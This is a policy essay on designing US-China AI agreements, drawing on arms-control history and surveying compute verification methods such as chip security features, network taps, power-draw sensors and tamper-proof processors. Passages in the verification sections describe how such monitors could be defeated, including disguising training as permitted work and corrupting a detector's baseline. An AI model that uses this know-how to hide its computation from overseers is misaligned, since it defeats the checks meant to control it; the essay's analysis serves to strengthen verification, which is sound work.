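The convention had been in force for fourteen years when Pasechnik defected. Breaches were harder to notice than a gun pointed at a ship, because the equipment that grows germs for a weapon also grows them for a vaccine. Compliance also brought neither side a daily benefit. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, so the Soviet Union could expect American restraint whether or not it complied.

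There was suspicion on the Soviet side too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own until he visited their former sites in 1991. A government that complied had no way to prove it. Negotiators later spent years working on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

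R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talking to Beijing but warns that the talks must not drift toward enforceable limits, citing the convention and the Washington Naval Treaty, which also started with talks. The convention seems to be better evidence against unenforceable limits than against enforceable ones.

Data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but a ban on algorithm research would be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons programme, also suggests that a closed state can keep a secret among far more people than the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies.

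### A pause, a withdrawal and a pledge on hacking

The nuclear test moratorium is the nearest precedent for a pause in AI training. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, each by its own announcement, while they negotiated a treaty. They never agreed on what counted as a test. Scientists at Los Alamos later ran about 35 secret experiments that used real bomb parts but produced almost no nuclear yield, and they regarded these as permissible. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

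On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Everybody could detect the explosions, but the preparations had gone unnoticed, and the United States was not ready to answer in kind. It resumed underground tests within two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until the following April. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

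Washington detected the Soviet violation almost immediately, but the pause still ended badly for it because it had taken the pause more seriously. The Soviet head start was unpleasant but not decisive. A country that let its AI projects lapse during a pause might fare worse. Still, the moratorium stopped the three governments' nuclear explosions for almost three years, at a time when they couldn't agree on a single article about inspection on their own soil.

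The withdrawals of 1991 went much better, though even less was written down. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals. Each removed thousands of weapons in far less time than it would have taken to negotiate a treaty.

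This is the exception to the rule about visible violations, probably because neither government wanted most of these weapons any more. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both leaders worried that some of its warheads would end up in the wrong hands. American officials later said that Russia had not finished withdrawing its ground forces' weapons, but without inspections nobody could confirm or disprove this. The method could suit AI if both countries found some system more dangerous than useful to themselves. Both are now trying to get more frontier models, so it would be a poor way to limit those.

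In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help its companies compete. The pledge sensibly excluded ordinary espionage, which neither government would have given up. But the exclusion made violations harder to prove, because investigators had to show both who had broken into a company's network and what the hackers meant to do with the files.

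The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By then American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising his armed forces and pursuing corruption in them. Washington also threatened sanctions shortly before the summit. The pledge may have prolonged the decline a little, but it can't have started it. In 2018, amid a trade war, American officials accused China of breaking the promise, and Beijing denied it.

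Of the seven loose cases, this one is the most technically similar to AI. The intruders worked through computers, private companies suffered the damage, and each government could deny responsibility. The early success depended on a specific American threat, so goodwill alone doesn't explain it.

### Case by case, inside a treaty

In 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together known as SALT I. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only a few defences against them. Each government used its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, to check the other's compliance, and promised not to hide anything from the other's monitoring.

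The two governments also set up the Standing Consultative Commission. Delegations met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva, and kept their discussions private. The commission had no inspectors and couldn't rule on anything. If one side saw something odd, it asked, and the other side explained or changed what it was doing.

In 1973, American satellites spotted new silos, possibly extra launchers, at Soviet missile bases. Soviet delegates said the silos were for launch control, and American analysts kept watching and eventually agreed. Moscow complained that the shelters Americans put over missile silos during construction blocked the view from space, and the Americans later reduced the shelters. In 1976, Soviet delegates admitted that the Soviet Union was late in dismantling some old launchers. Washington insisted that no more of the replacement submarines begin sea trials until the dismantling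 was complete, and Moscow finished it within months.

This was muddling through, but it worked better than most because the treaty specified what the delegates should look for, satellites gave both sides some of the facts, and the same people met again six months later. A government could also correct a mistake without admitting it publicly. The governments had turned case-by-case handling into an institution that required them to delegate very little authority.

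The commission could not make a government stop something it badly wanted to do. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet delegates said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but the treaty's rule was exact enough to make this hard to believe. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called the commission an "Orwellian memory hole" for American complaints. In 1989, when Gorbachev wanted better relations, his foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

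The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, adding thousands to their arsenals while largely complying with the text. The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses, which neither side could easily replace with something else, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

A similar commission could suit AI well, because American and Chinese officials could use it to ask each other privately about a strange surge in a data centre's electricity use or an AI agent in the wrong network. Satellites would help them much less, though. And an agreement that capped chips while algorithms kept improving would repeat the mistake about warheads.

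### When the inspectors went home

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, while inspectors from each side monitored the other. Unlike the traffic code for ships, the treaty required a real sacrifice.

Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later developed a new cruise missile, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused it of a violation. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the missile at a forbidden range from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships, and then at a permitted range from a mobile launcher. American intelligence concluded that the two sets of tests together had allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied the accusation and accused the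 United States of other violations. The treaty's commission met to discuss the missile but did not resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also resented that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles.

New START, in force from 2011, gave the United States and Russia a detailed view of each other's long-range nuclear weapons through 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits on numbers. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement. No inspector had found a breach of the central limits, but inspections did not resume because relations between the two countries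 had collapsed.

Detailed agreements therefore also depend on political will, but they achieved more than loose ones before that will ran out. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years and New START 15. They also let governments argue about particular missiles instead of condemning each other in general terms, though it is hard to say how much this reduced tensions.

These treaties are the usual models for an AI agreement, but AI differs greatly from what they govern. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably. They also note that private companies develop much of it and that people disagree about its risks.

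Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because we can learn even from a method that worked for missiles but would fail for AI. One work in the review, by Jeffrey Ding, looks at cases in which American experts shared nuclear safety technology with rivals. Sharing was harder when the technology was complex, because experts then had to work closely together and risked revealing sensitive information. Safety technology for frontier models is surely closer to these complex cases than to a simple lock on a warhead.

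### Counting treaties instead of telling stories

Famous cases may be unusual, but *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos, 2012) uses a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, of which 103 concern economics, 47 security, 43 the environment and 41 human rights. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* finds that about half of these agreements have any procedure for settling disputes, and just over half provide for monitoring, which can mean that governments report on themselves. It also finds that 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an international organisation some part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

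Formal punishment provisions are rarer, appearing in 46 per cent of the economic agreements but only 17 per cent of those on security, or eight out of 47. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman offers a reason why governments usually avoid a related device, compulsory dispute settlement. It makes compliance more likely, but if a party still violates the agreement, the procedure adds to the parties' combined losses. Governments have to weigh these effects, and they often prefer a weaker commitment without compulsory dispute settlement.

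Koremenos argues that governments sometimes leave punishment out of an agreement on purpose because everyone understands that it could follow anyway, and gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. An agreement between two countries has even less need of a punishment clause, because neither has to organise anyone else before it retaliates. Formal punishments can also fail to threaten a powerful member. Koremenos counts the Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements with formal punishments, because members can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against itself. An AI treaty that sent violations to the Security Council would likewise let the United States and China veto their own punishment.

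Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed quantitative studies of treaties' effects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments wanted. The team found no measurable success overall in the other five fields, which included security.

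Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions. They found no such benefit from complaint procedures, oversight or transparency. At first sight, this suggests that inspectors alone may not be enough to make an AI agreement work.

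The study is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes SALT I, the INF Treaty, New START and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Oversight in a large treaty often means that a committee reads a government's report about itself, which is much weaker than counting missiles in a silo. Researchers can also fail to find an effect because their data are poor, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties have had too little rigorous study. Expulsion is also not an option in a two-country agreement, so enforcement between Washington and Beijing would depend on retaliation.

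Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification, and studies that measured it from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty change behaviour more than the law does afterwards. If so, an informal agreement might provide much of the benefit. But governments may also sign after they have already begun to change, as Beijing apparently did with commercial hacking.

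### Easy problems attract loose agreements

Governments choose the form of an agreement partly by how hard the problem is. They can settle an easy problem informally, but they negotiate detailed terms and inspections when they expect the other side to be tempted to cheat. The success of the hotline and the failures around the INF Treaty are therefore weak evidence that loose agreements work better.

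In a hypothetical example, loose agreements succeed on 90 per cent of easy problems and 20 per cent of hard ones, while detailed agreements succeed on 95 per cent and 50 per cent. Governments make 100 of each, but 80 of the loose agreements are on easy problems and 80 of the detailed ones are on hard problems. Then 76 loose agreements succeed (72 easy and 4 hard), compared with 59 detailed ones (19 easy and 40 hard). Someone who compared only the totals would recommend loose agreements, even though detailed ones do better on both kinds of problem.

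The numbers are invented, but governments do seem to sort agreements this way. In the sample Koremenos analysed, a strong incentive to cheat raised the probability of formal punishments by about 30 percentage points on average, while having only two countries in the agreement lowered it by about 20. The school orchestras that Downs and colleagues describe illustrate a related problem.

Selection effects can also make detailed agreements look more effective than they are. Negotiators finish a long treaty only when both leaders want the result, so much of the compliance credited to inspections may be due to the leaders' own wishes. Gorbachev would probably have removed some of his medium-range missiles without the INF Treaty. A list of signed agreements also omits failed talks, such as those over the Baruch Plan and at Reykjavik, so it hides the main drawback of demanding terms, which is that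 rivals may not agree to them.

A more informative comparison keeps the country and the type of weapon roughly constant. Moscow cheated on the biological convention, which had no inspectors. It later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has them, and declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In 2017 the inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of that declared stock. Inspection can't explain the whole difference, because chemical stocks are bulkier and easier to count than germs, and Russia in the 1990s was weaker and friendlier than the Soviet Union had been.

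The inspectors also did not find everything. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury that came from an undeclared programme. The chemical convention survived the deception because a few grams of poison could not change the balance of power. An AI agreement could survive a small hidden project only if the project were also unlikely to change that balance.

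## Are there intermediate arrangements that leaders might sign?

Washington and Beijing could sign an agreement that does more than set up a hotline but less than a full treaty. It could postpone its strict rules, omit a joint body, require a halt only after a warning sign, show inspectors less, or expire after a few months. Any of these changes might make it easier for a leader to sign, but he would still want to know whether the deal leaves his country less exposed than a full treaty would. He would also want to know whether it helps him detect cheating sooner, since retaliation can't deter cheating that he discovers too late.

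### A framework first and protocols later

Governments can sign a general agreement now, known as a framework convention, and add binding rules later in separate protocols that each state may accept or refuse. The AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 could grow into such a convention. An early protocol might define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it. Later ones might require both countries to declare their largest data centres and eventually to limit training.

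Signing a general framework first and agreeing on binding limits later worked for the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required little more than research and exchange of information. Thirty months later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set binding cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone. Between the two agreements, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so the framework was not the only reason for the success. Climate policy began in the same way in 1992 but went much less well. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set no limit on China's emissions.

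*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for a framework convention on AI. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour one but worry that it could be too broad. They would therefore list the future protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them, and decide early how verification will work. They would also offer members economic benefits such as market access.

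There is good reason to expect leaders to sign a framework agreement, because signing exposes nothing. The new vulnerabilities come only with a later protocol on inspections, and until then violations would take about as long to detect as they do now. Either government can stop before agreeing to that protocol, and a timetable would make the delay embarrassing but couldn't prevent it.

### Matching rules with no joint body

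Each government can also regulate its own companies and invite the other to do the same. The United States might require companies to test frontier models before release for the ability to hack hospitals and power grids. It could announce that it will extend the rule to models that companies use only internally if China adopts a similar rule within six months. If China does not, the United States would not extend the rule and would have lost little.

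The psychologist Charles Osgood recommended much the same method to the superpowers in 1962. He wanted a government to announce each step in advance, keep it small enough that the country could still defend itself, and ask the other side to respond. The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 were a larger and faster version of this, though both superpowers were giving up weapons they no longer wanted.

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir looks for restraints that benefit each country whatever its rival does. He proposes a direct line for crises and human authorisation for any use of lethal force. Authorisation is in each country's own interest, he argues, because an army whose machines escalate without permission endangers itself first. He says such rules require no trust, and that each government that keeps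 them builds a limited record of compliance that could support deeper cooperation.

He is right about the direct line. The rule on lethal force seems less likely to hold, because commanders will want to decide faster than their enemies. Downs and colleagues' warning about easy promises applies to the record, since leaders would learn little from it about how a rival behaves when restraint is hard.

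Matching domestic rules reveal less than any other design because no foreigners enter a country's data centres. For the same reason, they barely shorten the delay in detecting violations. US officials could read a new Chinese law within a day and still not know for years whether Chinese officials were applying it to a military laboratory.

### A pause that waits for a trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. It would work as follows:

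1. Governments set a training threshold in FLOP. Their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, revise it over time.
2. The institutes examine every model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors may check the company's security and its handling of risk.
3. Cloud companies report how much computation their customers use, and governments track sales of chips and inspect sites.
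4. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the government responsible makes sure that its development pauses.

A conditional promise to pause suits leaders who disagree about the danger. Suppose a pause would set a country back 10 points on the scale used earlier for a strategic loss. A president who sees a 5 per cent chance that the institutes will ever demand a pause expects to lose 0.5 points (0.05 × 10). One who puts the chance at 60 per cent expects to lose 6, but also thinks a pause would be necessary if they demanded it. Both might sign, although they would never agree on an immediate halt.

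However, the audits and chip records have to start before the trigger is met, because otherwise nobody would know when it had been, so some of the exposure begins at once. The treaty reduces this exposure by relying on national institutes, which may only be able to examine secret models in their own countries. An American company would show its model to American officials, but Washington would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work.

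Governments would also struggle to define the trigger. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The threshold only selects models for testing, and the tests are immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and Britain's institute says that tests can't certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may not be dangerous. He would prefer tests that could persuade anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

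Inconclusive results are likely, and the proposal is unclear about what should happen then. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. If they can't tell, the first rule suggests that the company should stop, while the second allows it to continue. The country that is ahead would insist on the second rule.

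Amir doubts that a triggered pause would hold. He argues that each government would have to stop while suspecting that its rival had not, with no way to check. A one-sided stop also leaves most of a danger in place if rival systems pose it too. Amir adds that when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had caused concern.

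Triggers have worked better for releasing countries from a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 restricted battleship guns to 14 inches but allowed 16 if Japan had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. Everybody could see whether Japan had accepted the limit, whereas an AI trigger would depend on experts' judgement of a secret model.

### Verification that reveals less

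Engineers can try to find ways for a government to prove one thing about its computing, such as that nobody trained a model above the limit, without revealing anything else. If they succeed, Coe and Vaynman's model implies that rivals can tolerate more inspection.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking the computing that a country declares and making sure that it has no undeclared computing. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own once fully developed. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

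| Layer | What it measures | What can stay secret | How ready it is | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip did | Models, data and code | Basic versions are on sale, but weak against great powers | Tampering, or flaws planted by a supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The data itself, which stays on site | Mostly designs | Tampering, or computing that bypasses the taps |
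| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | What the chips are computing in detail | Tested on single chips | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Anything unrelated to a violation | Nearly ready | A few loyal or frightened accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Anything outside the agreed questions | Nearly ready | People who lie well |
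| National intelligence | Whatever spies and sensors find | Only what a country manages to hide | In use | Concealment and deception |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view in their survey for MIRI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Most of the methods they cover need years of research, but physical access can often replace the missing technology. A leader who wants an agreement soon must therefore give inspectors more physical access than a leader who can wait.

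One of the simpler methods in their survey limits the connections between chips. Owners could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors wouldn't need to read any code.

#### Taps and sealed records

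Cankaya's June 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines several of these methods into a system for existing data centres. Taps on the network cables would record what the chips do, but the records would stay in the building. The inspecting country would receive only a short code calculated from each record. Nobody could reconstruct the record from its code, but if the owner later altered the record, the code would no longer match.

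Inspectors then choose some records at random. The owner feeds these into a sealed set of computers, which repeat the work and release only an answer in a form both governments have agreed on, such as "permitted" or "forbidden". A random sample can be enough, because a government that wants to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it once. If one record in a thousand is forbidden, a sample of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance.

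Innocent errors could damage the agreement more than deliberate cheating. When a record and its code don't match, inspectors can't immediately tell whether the cause is fraud, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Cankaya expects to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one check of honest work in a million failed, three million checks a day would produce three false alarms, and a real violation could be mistaken for one of them. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate each alarm until they could attribute it to error or malice.

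People would still have to watch who enters the building, guard the cables and check the equipment. The system would protect a company's training methods better than having an inspector read its code, but the company would have foreigners or their cameras on its premises. Nobody has yet built the whole system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the taps, which engineers would still have to build and test against attacks.

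#### Power sensors

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one, and a probe around the power cable can record that pattern without the owner's help. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used power sensors to distinguish training from other work on one Nvidia chip with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. An improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training for three of the four methods.

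In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded a chip doing only what its owner had declared, and the detector flagged anything that looked different. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training with a median delay of three seconds, which is short enough for a government monitoring declared chips.

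But he used one chip and a small model, and he didn't test an owner who adapts to the detector. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This is only a rough guide to the work involved, because one alarm is too few to estimate a rate and inspectors could combine readings from many chips.

Kimpson also found a more worrying failure, in which the detector misses hidden training and raises no false alarms. This can happen if the owner secretly trained a model earlier, while inspectors were recording what permitted work looks like. The inspecting government would then feel safer than it was.

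Governments may refuse to let foreigners attach probes to individual chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what a meter on a whole data centre could detect instead. Training is still visible at that level but harder to distinguish.

#### Chips that report or enforce limits

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, in a case that wipes its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The processor could certify that training a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking large training runs once a licence expires. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security.

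A chip that can enforce a limit also creates a vulnerability, because anyone able to withhold the next licence could shut down the other country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design so that anyone can check it, and say changes could require approval from several states. These safeguards might not satisfy Beijing, which distrusts much milder features. After American politicians called for chips that report their location, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. Nvidia denies that its chips have any.

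Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange signals with a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software for American audits, and that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* says the software can't identify smuggled chips by itself. The software supports American export controls rather than an agreement with China, but it gives engineers practice at tracking chips on a large scale.

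#### Pilots, and what they can't reach

Companies can already prove less sensitive things. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how organisations can inspect code together and then run it on data that each keeps private. The demonstration depended on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that hides data while the chip works on it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against American or Chinese hackers. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed another early use, proving that a company is running the same model that outsiders tested.

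Two companies with a commercial interest in verification are working on pilots. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system that checks a data centre's work by repeating it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out a plan to equip two servers of eight chips each, let an independent team attack them, and publish the results even if they are bad. Sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier data centre uses, but most of these methods have not been tested by independent attackers.

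Sensors and taps can monitor only the data centres that inspectors have found. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other controls do, as dangerous AI needs less computing. Satellites reliably find sites with the power of about 10,000 H100 chips, which is more than 600 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Governments could do better with inspectors and spies. If they also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start.

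Hidden sites also weaken the argument for many layers. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, one violation in 64 would escape. A hidden site full of older chips has no taps, inspectors' sensors or reporting processors, which leaves only whistleblowers, interviews and spies. One violation in eight would then escape, or more if the state can frighten its employees into silence.

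*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents themselves. A government's agents would obey its orders unless an order would break a particular treaty, so an agent might refuse to enter the other country's hospital networks even with no inspector watching. This could make monitoring less intrusive, if engineers can get agents to interpret treaties reliably. The other government would still have to check that these are the agents in use, and that nobody keeps agents without this constraint elsewhere.

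### Short terms and an easy exit

A deal could lapse after six months unless both governments renew it. The United States and China already make time-limited agreements. Their trade truce runs until January 2027, and in 2023 and 2024 they extended their 1979 science agreement by six months at a time before renewing it in a narrower form.

A short-term agreement limits how far a rival can catch up before the other country is free to race again. It should also shorten the haggling Fearon describes, because less depends on the exact terms. But it doesn't protect secrets, because an inspector who learns a training method still knows it after the agreement ends.

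An easy exit also makes cheating harder to deter. In the repeated game described earlier, governments that valued the next period at 0.9 times the present one could tolerate a detection lag of six periods. If there is also a 10 per cent chance in each period that the deal will lapse and both will race, that value falls to 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). Three periods at 0.81 reduce the value of the future as much as six at 0.9, so the tolerable lag falls to three periods. A fixed final date is worse, because both governments may cheat just before it. Automatic renewal unless one side objects would reduce this problem.

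Most arms control treaties already let a member leave, usually after a few months' notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. A notice period protects the other country only if it can restart its own projects before the period ends.

Negotiators would have to decide what happens if the two governments fail to renew the limits. If the limits expire by default, whichever country gains more from racing can end them by doing nothing. Petrie and colleagues' chips offer the opposite default, because they could stop working unless updated about every three months. That would give both governments a strong reason to renew, but few leaders would consider the agreement easy to leave.

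| Design | Does it reduce the new vulnerabilities? | Does it shorten the detection lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with later protocols | It postpones them until a protocol requires inspections | Not until then, except for incidents that governments choose to report |
| Matching domestic rules | Yes for secrets, but a country that restrains itself alone may fall behind | Hardly at all |
| Pause with a trigger | Partly, since nobody stops before the trigger, but audits begin at once | Somewhat, if each government believes the other's auditors |
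| Verification that reveals less | Partly, but people still guard the sites, and chips that enforce limits add a danger | Greatly at declared sites, perhaps to seconds, but very little at hidden ones |
| Short terms with easy withdrawal | It limits the loss of a lead but not the loss of secrets | No, and the deal needs a shorter lag to hold |

Governments can combine these designs. For example, a six-month deal to declare and meter the largest data centres would expose less than MIRI's treaty and give earlier warning than a hotline. It would still miss smaller sites, and both governments would have to accept some foreign equipment.

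### Should small agreements come first?

People who want to start small say modest agreements build trust, habits and technical skill. Nuclear testing is a good example. Washington and Moscow signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but the United States didn't ratify it for sixteen years, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. By June 1990 the two governments had agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force that December. The experiment didn't limit any weapons, but it resolved the measurement question that had blocked the treaty. Relations were also improving quickly, which must have helped.

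The policy researcher David Manheim argues that governments can start negotiating an AI treaty before anyone has settled its text. Countries that make concessions in a treaty usually begin with a shared goal and work out the details in the talks, and many treaties let members update the rules later. He gives the example of nuclear weapons, where governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war and then made a series of treaties on testing, proliferation and missiles. For AI, he thinks the goal should be that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe.

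This is a good answer to people who say that talks are premature, but it depends on the shared goal, and Trump and Xi have not said that they share this one. Governments called for the World Health Organization's pandemic treaty in 2021, for example, without agreeing on what it should achieve, and Manheim thinks the resulting text contains almost no real commitments. He also admits that the world was lucky nuclear weapons developed slowly enough for treaties to follow.

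Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that even a partial or badly executed Plan A would be worthwhile. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that its core of verification and very strong transparency would "go pretty far" and that poor versions could develop into better ones. A partial version might let auditors count each country's chips and see what its companies are researching, without capping capabilities. That would shorten the detection lag before anyone had to slow down. But it would also require access that both governments now refuse, and shared research would help China catch up. So Greenblatt's argument supports starting with inspections more than starting with a hotline.

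Critics of small steps reply that weak agreements use up political will. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and the superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after it than before. Governments didn't finish negotiating a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. But without the 1963 treaty, the superpowers might have kept testing in the atmosphere and still not banned underground tests.

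Experimental evidence supports the same worry. For *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose a painless measure that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The researchers suggest that the painless measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Telling them how little it would achieve helped remove the effect. By analogy, a government that announces an AI hotline should say plainly that it doesn't limit anyone's AI, although leaders rarely present agreements that way.

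Weak verification may also be more dangerous than no verification, because it can give false assurance. A president whose sensors show nothing unusual in China may delay his own precautions, but Kimpson's corrupted detector would also have shown nothing unusual. Governments can reduce this risk by secretly giving a monitor some forbidden work to check whether it detects it, though this wouldn't expose every kind of corruption Kimpson tested.

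Tyler John, who is working on verification technology, has said he wants "more nimble plans" than Plan A. He was agreeing with Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction was that too many unlikely things had to go right. If a plan needs ten independent steps to succeed and each has an 80 per cent chance, all ten succeed only about 11 per cent of the time. In a more nimble plan, each step would be useful even if the next one never happened. On reflection, though, Hobbhahn decided that Plan A looks improbable because the problem is hard. A less demanding plan might be more likely to happen but still fail to prevent the catastrophe.

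Much depends on how soon superintelligence arrives, as in the wider debate about muddling through. If it is two years away, even a negotiation as quick as the thirty-month one on ozone would take too long.

A small agreement that produced a register of large data centres or a set of tested sensors would save months if leaders suddenly wanted a stricter deal, whereas a declaration that AI should be safe would give them nothing to use. American and Chinese engineers could repeat the 1988 experiment with two small clusters that contain no secret models. Each team would attach its sensors to the other's chips and try to detect training that the other was trying to hide. Neither country would have to slow down, and both would learn how often the sensors fail.
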